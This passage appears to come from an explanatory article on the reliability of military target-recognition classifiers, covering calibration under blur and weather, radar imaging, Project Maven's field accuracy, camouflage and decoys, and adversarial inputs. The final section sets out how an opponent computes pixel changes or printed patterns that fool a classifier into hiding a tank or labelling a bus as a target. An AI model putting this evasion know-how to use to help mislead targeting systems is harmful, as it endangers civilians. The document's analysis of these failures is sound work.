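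More training images helped mainly with the objects in them. The researchers retrained an older network, AlexNet, with images of the 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other models of the same kinds of object, the error rate fell from 99.8% to 89.2%, and a third of the images received a wrong label with a score above 0.7. An army that trained its classifier on one model of fuel lorry from every angle could not assume that the classifier would recognise a different model.

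### Blur, noise and bad weather

Ovadia and colleagues also ran the best-known early test of calibration under worsening conditions. They trained networks on two collections of photographs, one with ten labels and the other, ImageNet, with 1,000. They then tested the networks on photographs that a program had damaged in 16 ways, including noise, blur, fog, snow and pixelation, each at five strengths. As the damage grew, accuracy fell and the gap between confidence scores and accuracy widened.

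The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy. The gap was at least the middle value in half of the damaged versions and at least the upper value in a quarter of them.

| Method | Ten labels, middle | Ten labels, upper | ImageNet, middle | ImageNet, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax score | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
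| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

If the gap were 0.288 at every score, labels scored 0.9 would be right about 61% of the time. Temperature scaling closes much of the gap when the damage is light, but its error grows considerably as the damage gets worse. This is expected, since the correction was chosen on clean photographs.

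Dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best on heavily damaged images. All ten were trained on the same photographs but started from different random settings. They tend to give the same label to a clear image, so the average score stays high. On damaged images they tend to make different mistakes, as the networks tested on strange poses did, so averaging spreads the score over several labels. Running ten networks takes ten times the computation, which is a lot for a drone's small computer. Five networks gave most of the benefit, while making a single network larger did not help.

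These results are from 2019, and the 2021 study that found newer families of networks well calibrated on ImageNet also found that their calibration worsens less under such shifts. Simulated damage is also simpler than real conditions. A program can add fog of a set strength to a clean photograph, but real fog also changes how people drive, where vehicles park and what else is in the picture.

### Radar images

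Armies use radar partly to avoid these problems. A radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works in the dark, and its waves pass through cloud and smoke. Maven takes in radar data for this reason. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses while its aircraft or satellite moves, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. A longer antenna can distinguish smaller details, so a radar small enough for an aircraft can show features about 30 centimetres across.

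The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but a photograph records the direction that light came from, while the radar measures the distance that each pulse travelled. The top of a tall vehicle is closer to an airborne radar than its base, so it appears shifted towards the radar, as if the vehicle were leaning over. The vehicle also blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it and so casts a radar shadow. If the radar looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, an object of height h on flat ground has

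shadow length = h / tan θ

shift of the top = h × tan θ

The table applies these formulas to a drilling rig three metres high.

| Angle below the horizontal | Shadow | Shift of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 17° | 9.8 m | 0.9 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

In a radar image taken at a depression angle of 15°, the rig's shadow is longer than the rig, which hardly leans. At 60°, the shadow has almost disappeared, and the top of the rig appears on the ground several metres in front of it.

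A vehicle's radar image also depends on the direction it faces. A flat metal panel acts as a mirror for radio waves, so it looks bright only when it faces the radar almost exactly. For a panel of length L and a radar wavelength λ, the strong echo covers an angle of roughly 0.44 × λ/L radians. For a two-metre panel and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, typical of such radars, this is less than half a degree. An image with 30-centimetre detail combines echoes from an arc of about 3°, so the panel appears as a bright line if it faces any point on that arc. If the lorry turns by 5°, the line vanishes and other parts become bright. Corners where metal surfaces meet return strong echoes over a wider range of angles, and adding a crane, a fuel drum or a lattice mast creates new corners. Civilian equipment can therefore change a lorry's radar image a great deal, even when a person would still recognise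 the lorry in a photograph.

A radar classifier therefore needs training images from many angles, and few public images of military vehicles exist. The most used collection, MSTAR, comes from US military trials in the 1990s. In its standard test, researchers train a classifier on images of ten vehicle types taken at 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. As the table shows, two degrees make little difference at such shallow angles, so a good result on this test gives almost no information about what the classifier would do at 45°.

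### The Air Force missile test

One public account of a military system gives both its accuracy and its confidence. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target recogniser. The military news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the original source of this often retold story. The program first worked with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then with a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and added that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

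The 90% is thus the program's own confidence. Simpson did not say that the Air Force had measured 90% accuracy or believed the program had achieved it. Retellings have blurred this and other details. In 2026, Military Times attributed the 25% to "real conditions", but the original describes only a test.

Three labels in four were wrong. If 90% was the average score, the gap between score and accuracy was 0.65, more than twice the upper value for any method in the table of damaged photographs. A threshold slightly below 0.9 might have accepted most of the wrong labels. This is the dangerous kind of changed-conditions shift, and it occurred in a military program where the objects were missiles.

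The account supports few further conclusions because it omits the type of sensor, the number of images and how the program calculated its confidence. It is also unclear whether an error meant a missed missile or a wrong label. The second sensor was probably not a synthetic aperture radar, because such radars have to look to the side. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so nobody outside the test can separate their effects, although writers often attribute the failure to the angle.

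Simpson blamed the training data, as did Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whose work the article cites. Cummings calls a system brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and traces this to data with too much of one viewpoint. The problem is harder for armies than for makers of driverless cars, who can photograph pedestrians and streetlights freely, because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce. Researchers increasingly make up for the shortage with synthetic images. Alcorn and colleagues used similar computer-made views for retraining, which helped with the exact objects in the set but much less with others of the same kind.

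Poor data explains why the program was wrong, but it does not fully explain why it was confident. Ordinary training also contributed, because it does not teach a classifier to give low scores to views absent from its training data.

### Maven in desert, snow and jungle

The most quoted figures for a system in military use concern Project Maven. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell in other environments. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the Bloomberg report's favourable opening example, a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The software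 picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

A figure like "60%" could be the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right. A commander needs the first number to judge the risk of missing tanks and the second to judge the risk of hitting something else. The wording of the press reports suggests the first meaning but doesn't confirm it.

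Accounts of Maven's early performance differ widely. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with an accuracy of about 80%. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, describes early detections in Somalia that were wrong more than half the time. These accounts may concern different places and versions of the software, but both could also be true of the same one, because a detector can find most of the objects present while most of its detections are false. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. If 20 square kilometres contained 50 Russian vehicles and the software found 40 of them, it would have found 80% of the vehicles,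 but with 200 false detections as well, only one detection in six would be real.

Later accounts confirm that performance falls when the surroundings change. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused trouble, but the review gives no percentage for it. Manson gave none either in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the Carnegie Endowment's Jon Bateman. She recalled that in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv. The 30% figure for snow may therefore be out of date,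 but no newer public figure has replaced it.

Retraining clearly helped. By May 2022, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Maven's detections to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it shared 267. Maven can also detect things that people miss. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, while the software took less than a second on the same video. A tool like this can save a civilian's life even if many of its detections are wrong, as long as people treat them as a reason to look again.

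A system can also detect a vehicle correctly without identifying who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a vehicle that Maven detected during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, after US personnel had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. An accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success regardless of who was in the vehicle.

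Moving the algorithms onto weapons has proved harder. In Manson's account, automatic target recognition on drones has not succeeded, although algorithms trained on a large collection of images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Some of the planners she spoke to would accept such a system in a war at sea, because commercial ships would have had time to leave the area and whatever the software detects there would probably be hostile. That argument relies much more on what is known about the area than on the classifier, and it would fail if a fishing boat had stayed behind.

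### Figures the public does not have

The Maven figures show that accuracy falls in jungle and snow, but they include no confidence scores, so they cannot establish whether confidence fell too or how well a threshold would have worked. The Air Force test has figures for both accuracy and confidence, but not the details needed to interpret them.

Secrecy accounts for much of this. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Kraus notes, and its budget is classified. So is the number of US strikes its algorithms have aided, according to Shabibi. Official and semi-official descriptions of Maven mostly concern speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more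 than 2,000 from the Iraq war. The report gives no accuracy rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy".

The agency appears to be testing more systematically. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a document that sets out what a model does and how well. The agency had accredited two models by then, one from its own Maven programme. However, accreditation is informative only about the conditions it covers. A useful card would list, for each combination of terrain, weather, sensor and angle, how many objects the testers used, how many labels above the threshold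 were right, and how many civilian objects received a military label. It would also need a row for objects outside every listed category, such as drilling rigs.

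## Camouflage and decoys

An army that expects drones overhead deliberately changes the look of its equipment. Camouflage makes a real target look less like the targets a classifier learned to recognise, while a decoy makes a worthless object look like one of them.

Camouflage tends to produce out-of-distribution inputs, which a system that checks for unfamiliar inputs might flag. A decoy may lie well inside the training distribution, so the network can give it a high confidence score without triggering any such check.

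### Away from the training images, or towards them

The three-feature classifier that output 0.98 for the drilling rig can illustrate this. Its weights and the feature strengths below are invented. The last column gives a simple measure of unfamiliarity, the straight-line distance between an object's three feature strengths and those of an ordinary launcher.

| Object | Tubes | Cab | Windows | Score for "rocket launcher" | Distance from an ordinary launcher |
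|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real launcher, plain paint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Real launcher, bold stripes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Plywood launcher on a scrapped truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Drilling rig | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system reports a plywood launcher and misses a real launcher camouflaged with stripes. Adding a check for unfamiliar objects would not help, because the real launcher is the object least like the training images.

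A decoy would rarely match a real vehicle exactly, but it only has to match in the features that the network uses. Details that a person would notice up close may never reach the network. In an image where each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, a ten-metre vehicle is 50 pixels long, and a real vehicle's bolts and hoses or a decoy's wood grain are too small to see.

### Branches, nets and painted stripes

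Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector, a network that both finds and labels objects, on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. When tested on seven of those kinds, it scored 86.6 on plain vehicles, on a 100-point scale that rewards correct labels and accurate positions. It scored 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide heat as well as colour. Among the types of camouflage, the score was lowest for foliage (54.1) and highest for multi-spectral covers (75.4), which follow a vehicle's shape, although the multi-spectral test included only four kinds of vehicle.

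The photographs show vehicles from close up at ground level, so most remain plainly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar vehicles apart when leaves or nets hid their details. Camouflage can therefore cause a wrong label as well as a missed vehicle. The combined score does not separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones, so the experiment does not show how many wrong labels a confidence threshold would have stopped.

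Since late May 2026, Russian trucks have appeared in much more conspicuous paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described photographs of Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the outer surface, including the wheels, and resemble the dazzle paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

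The photographs establish only that Russian trucks in Ukraine have zebra stripes. The explanation for the stripes comes from Russian military bloggers. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that one blogger called them an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Another named the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks.

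Outside experts have explained why the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy pointed out, in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, that recognition software learns texture, markings and colours as well as shape, and that Russian vehicles tend to share the same paint schemes. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes the laboratory's Todd Humphreys as saying that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". Neither account includes a measured result for a drone's software against a striped truck.

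People closer to the war have been sceptical. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way. According to Charter 97 (2026), the Russian channel Two Majors gave pictures of the trucks to the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok and reported that they recognised both the truck and the camouflage. Neither account is strong evidence, because a commander has reason to belittle an enemy's trick and the models behind those chatbots are far larger than anything a small drone carries.

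The stripes would matter most where software searches for trucks without a person. Newdick observes that they make a truck easier for a person to notice. They also do little against a thermal camera. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a human always authorises a strike. But the Hornet's onboard software can pick out targets for the operator to confirm or adjust. If the stripes keep a truck's score below the threshold, the software may never suggest the truck to the operator.

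### How long a pattern lasts

The usual objection to vivid camouflage is that software soon learns to recognize it. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reported that AI experts expect any striking pattern to work only briefly. Humphreys expects a repeating cycle in which engineers retrain a classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the Russians change the paint, and the engineers retrain it again. Newdick notes that an army could even teach a drone to hunt for a distinctive pattern. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, had already asked whether patches that researchers compute to fool software count as camouflage.

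Detectors may need far fewer real photographs to learn to find camouflaged vehicles than Humphreys suggests. Stein and colleagues used image-generating software to add foliage and netting to existing photographs, then retrained the detector with one altered picture for every three originals. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, though its training included no real photographs of them. Adding black bars instead of foliage and netting raised the score to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

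The software had little information about what multi-spectral covers look like, and the retrained detector scored slightly lower on them than before (70.9 against 75.4). After the researchers gave the software 14 pairs of example images, the detector scored between 76.5 and 79.8, depending on the mix of training images. Social media may already supply that many examples of the zebra trucks.

Repainting is also easy, however. Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its parked bombers in 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had trouble recognising a tyre-covered aircraft from above. Newdick recounts that she also saw a risk that programmers would spend a lot of time on each pattern and gain little once a new one appeared. The reply is right about any single pattern, but each new one may still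 protect some vehicles until the software can recognise it.

### Dummies on the ground

That reply is much weaker against a good decoy, because the decoy looks like the real weapon. Decoys are common in Ukraine, but reporters know far more about the decoys the armies build than about how recognition software responds to them.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk that brought Russian soldiers out of a bunker within two minutes. He proposes aiming similar tricks at the automated chain that senses and classifies targets, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so this caution runs against his commercial interest and deserves some weight.

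In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported dummy air defence positions along roads in occupied territory and published a photograph of one. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, adds that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. This is a reasonable inference, because a network trained on photographs of soldiers learns clothing, posture and equipment, and a mannequin in uniform has all three. A thermal camera would be harder to deceive unless the mannequin were heated.

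Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and rocket launchers, mostly from China, under a customs code that indicates plastic sheeting. Brüggmann also writes that the dummies imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar, though this is less firmly established than the trade data. If it is true, comparing several sensors would be less useful than it sounds, since each would support the same wrong label.

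A dummy can also protect a real weapon nearby. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described footage from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade of a dummy Kozerog launcher in plain view at a Russian position. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, said real firing positions are often close to such dummies, so Ukrainian operators searching for the source of Russian fire may find the dummy first. He also described a wrecked tank that the Russians had made to look like the one that had just fired, which was in a well-camouflaged shelter nearby.

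Both tricks target human operators, and the report makes no claim about software, but software could make them more effective. A list of detections sorted by score would put the exposed dummy at the top and the camouflaged weapon near the bottom, or leave the weapon out. The label "tank" would even be correct for the wreck, as it would be for the turretless tanks that caused problems for Maven.

Ukraine also uses decoys. According to UNITED24 Media (2026), a Russian BM-35 drone struck a mock-up of an F-16 in January 2026. Operators can reportedly steer this drone in real time over a satellite link, so the strike is evidence that the decoy fooled people, but not evidence about how a classifier would respond. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian air defence decoys made of painted wood, metal and broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake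 radar and launchers around, and tends to them after a strike so that the Russians believe they hit something real. Watching for a few more minutes would probably be enough to identify the drilling rig correctly, but it could make an attacker more confident that one of these decoys is real.

People have chosen most of the targets so far, but that is changing. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could lock onto a target but still relied on people to distinguish one target from another. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects its own targets, and that Russia unveiled another such drone, the Geran-4, in 2026. A decoy only has to fool the software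 on these drones.

### Decoy drones

Russia also sends decoys into the air. Since 2024 it has launched unarmed Gerbera drones, made of foam, and wooden Parodiya drones alongside armed Shahed and Geran drones. Foam and wood reflect little radar energy, so the decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector and returns them the way they came. For an ideal lens of radius a and a radar wavelength λ,

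radar cross-section = 4π³a⁴ / λ²

An object's radar cross-section is the area it appears to have on radar. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a lens 10 centimetres across has a cross-section of about 0.86 square metres, roughly that of a solid metal ball a metre wide. A classifier that relied on the strength of the echo could not tell that the drone behind the lens was a few kilograms of foam.

According to media reports that Maurin cites, decoys made up half of the drones in some swarms. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. ABC News' *Operation False Target* traced the plan to late 2022 and described the decoys as indistinguishable on radar from armed drones. This is the best-documented success of decoys in the war, but it involves air defence crews who must decide in seconds and cannot risk letting an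 armed drone through. They may be right to fire at a drone even when they suspect it is a decoy.

A newer variation puts a fake part on a real weapon. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that some Shaheds carry mock-ups of the R-60, an air-to-air missile that would threaten aircraft hunting them. A classifier fooled by the mock-up would still correctly label the drone a Shahed and would be wrong only about how dangerous it is. The Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that defenders now needed a way to tell the fakes from real missiles.

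### What decoys do to a high score

Suppose a system issues an alert for every object it labels "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.95 or more. A district contains 100 real launchers and 1,000 other objects, such as lorries, cranes and drilling rigs. If 90 of the launchers and 10 of the other objects pass the threshold, 90% of the system's 100 alerts are right.

The enemy then sets out 100 decoys, and 85 of them trigger alerts. The system now issues 185 alerts, of which 90, or 49%, are right. A real launcher still gets the same score as it did the day before, and repeating the calibration test on the old photographs would give the same result. The same thing happened in Trumbull's example when a drone moved to a place with more school buses, except that here an opponent decides how many misleading objects there are.

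In general, if R real targets, N ordinary objects and D decoys pass the threshold at rates r, n and d,

share of alerts that are right = rR / (rR + nN + dD)

| Decoys in the district | Alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 20 | 117 | 77% |
| 100 | 185 | 49% |
| 300 | 355 | 25% |

Better performance on ordinary objects would barely help. With 100 decoys present, removing all ten false alerts from lorries, cranes and rigs would raise the share of alerts that are real launchers from 49% to 51%. A stricter threshold would also do little as long as decoys score about as high as launchers. If only 60 launchers and 57 decoys scored above 0.99, the share would still be 51%, and the army would miss 30 more launchers.

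The system improves only if it can reject decoys more often than launchers. Maurin expects that a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them, so a new decoy may work best when the enemy first meets it. Suppose engineers add a step that catches 80% of the decoys that now pass and wrongly rejects 10% of the real launchers. That leaves 81 launchers, 17 decoys and 10 other objects, so 75% of alerts are correct. This large improvement depends on a difference that the sensor can detect, and decoy builders can remove such differences. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports that many decoys already contain heat sources, and that engineers are looking at smoke generators and parts that emit false radar signals.

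### The danger to civilians

A strike on a plywood launcher in an empty field wastes a munition and harms nobody, but in a village street it can harm civilians as much as a strike on a real launcher. The law permits dummy weapons as a ruse of war, unlike feigning civilian status in order to attack, so attackers have to expect them. Attackers must also refrain from strikes whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attacker who treats a score of 0.97 as near certainty weighs that harm against the full advantage of destroying a launcher, but if 49% of such alerts are real, the expected advantage is only about half as large. The Russian mannequins along roads raise the same concern, since civilians may use those roads.

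Armies also use the same types of vehicle as civilians, so even a correct label does not show whether a vehicle is military. KAMAZ and Ural trucks carry ammunition, but civilian firms use them too. A classifier can correctly identify a KAMAZ truck without giving any evidence of whether it holds shells or cement. If an army responds by treating "truck" as a target label on a supply route, the score measures only how much a vehicle looks like a truck, and every truck driver on the route is at risk.

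*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) considers uncrewed attack boats that an enemy has disguised as fishing, sailing or leisure craft, so that a shore camera detects them but labels them harmless. The proposed defence learns from past ship-tracking data how ordinary boats move, then checks whether the speed and course measured by radar fit the label. The tests were entirely digital. The defence might well catch an attack boat racing towards a port, but a speeding leisure boat could also trigger it.

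A further risk is that retraining a network to recognise camouflaged targets may make it accept more civilian objects as targets too. Stein and colleagues found that their retraining did not reduce performance on uncamouflaged military vehicles, but they tested no civilian ones. Their artificial foliage included hay, and their netting included tarpaulins and hessian. Farmers and hauliers cover machinery and loads with the same materials. A network trained to find a howitzer under a tarpaulin might also mistake a covered drilling rig for one, and a test limited to military vehicles could not reveal this.

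Newdick argues that nothing else on the battlefield would look like the zebra trucks, so a drone could treat the pattern as hostile by default. In the Modern Ghana article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick is probably right about a whole truck in zebra stripes, but the network might learn only that bold stripes go with military trucks. Striped advertising on a van would then raise the van's military-truck score.

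An army short of time might lower the threshold instead of retraining the model. In this invented example, which has no decoys, camouflage has cut the number of launchers that pass the 0.95 threshold from 90 to 50.

| Situation | Launchers passing, of 100 | Other objects passing, of 1,000 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95, no camouflage | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Threshold 0.95, camouflage | 50 | 10 | 83% |
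| Threshold 0.80, camouflage | 80 | 60 | 57% |

The lower threshold recovers 30 missed launchers but adds 50 false alerts for lorries, cranes, rigs and other objects. A trial that used only camouflaged launchers would show the extra detections but none of these false alerts.

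## Inputs an opponent designs to fool the classifier

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, using knowledge of how classifiers fail, to cause a wrong output. It may be a digital image with changes too faint to notice, or a truck with a printed pattern on its roof. Someone who builds a plywood decoy launcher has to guess what will mislead the enemy's software, but an opponent who has a copy of the classifier, or of a similar one, can calculate what will work.

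### Searching for a change

Suppose an opponent wants the drone's classifier to label a lorry "rocket launcher". Let x be the image of the lorry, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let r be a list of small changes to those values. The opponent looks for the r that solves this problem:

maximise p(x + r), subject to |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where p is the score for "rocket launcher" and ε is the largest change the opponent will accept, perhaps one too small for a person to see. Training a network already involves calculating how each weight affects the output. The same calculus shows how each pixel value affects it, so the opponent need not try changes at random. Any label on the list can be the goal.

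Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes can be enough. Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the opponent moves each of n pixel values by ε in whichever direction helps the wrong label, and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by

ε × m × n

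A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 pixel values. Suppose a classifier's logits are weighted sums of these values, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights for "rocket launcher" and "lorry" differ by an average of 0.01 in absolute value. An opponent can shift every pixel value by 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, in whichever direction favours "rocket launcher". The logit for "rocket launcher" then gains 5.9 on the logit for "lorry". If these were the only two labels and "lorry" was ahead by 3, its score was 0.95. After the change, "rocket launcher" is ahead by 2.9 and its score is 0.95.

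Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because some would help the wrong label and others would hurt it. In this example they would typically shift the gap by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore label an image correctly despite a good deal of dirt or sensor noise and still be fooled by a much fainter change that an opponent has calculated.

A ReLU network is linear only within each of the regions described earlier, and later work disputed part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version lie in different regions, and that the network behaves less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The formula therefore helps explain why small changes add up, but it doesn't predict exactly how far a particular network's score will move.

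### The bus, the panda and the turtle

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in their best-known set "ostrich", including one of a school bus. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps of brightness out of 255.

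In one experiment on handwritten digits, a classifier still labeled about half of the images correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Calculated changes about one sixteenth as strong made it mislabel every image.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so a person would see the same panda in both versions. The neural network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with a score of 0.577 and the altered version "gibbon" with a score of 0.993.

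Networks made similar errors on images other than the panda. With larger changes that still left handwritten digits readable, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average score of 0.976. Another network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs and gave the wrong labels an average score of 0.966. A threshold of 0.95 would have let many of these errors through.

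Those changes existed only in digital files. Earlier attempts to move them into the physical world often failed when the camera shifted slightly or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) searched for one pattern that worked on average across many simulated distances, angles, lighting conditions and camera errors. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints.

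| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Photographs given that label | Given another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled the same objects correctly every time when they lacked the patterns. The researchers chose the wrong labels "rifle" and "espresso" at random, not because a turtle was especially easy to pass off as a weapon. They knew every detail of the network, Inception-v3, and photographed objects held at close range. In simulation, the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across 200 combinations of object and wrong label, but some worked far less well than others.

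Comparing labels across video frames would expose many of the errors that Alcorn and colleagues produced by turning vehicles. It would help much less against the turtle, because the classifier would label it "rifle" in most frames.

### What an opponent might want

An opponent could use an adversarial input to hide a military object, make a civilian object look like a target, or raise or lower a score without changing the label. The table gives an invented example of each, with a threshold of 0.95.

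| Aim | Object | Output before | Output after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a target | Tank | Tank, 0.97 | Car, 0.60 | The army misses a tank |
| Create a target | Bus | Bus, 0.97 | Armoured personnel carrier, 0.97 | The bus passes as a target |
| Raise a score | Lorry, already mislabelled | Rocket launcher, 0.60 | Rocket launcher, 0.99 | The lorry passes as a target |
| Lower a score | Rocket launcher | Rocket launcher, 0.97 | Rocket launcher, 0.50 | The army misses a launcher |

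Most research on overhead images has concerned hiding objects from detectors. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found that a patch much smaller than an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft, and that one pattern worked on several types of aircraft. Patches of random noise of a similar size had much less effect, so covering part of the aircraft did not account for the whole effect. The study inserted the patches digitally and left tests with real patches and other networks to future work. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) looked for patches that a person would hardly notice, arguing that nets and branches are impractical for aircraft and other large mobile equipment.

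Inputs that make a classifier report a false target directly endanger civilians, whereas hiding a tank usually only deprives the attacking army of a target. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) connects the bus and the turtle to the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Mistaking the bus for an ostrich was harmless because ostriches aren't military targets, but the search works for any label the opponent chooses, and the drone's list includes "tank" and "armoured personnel carrier".

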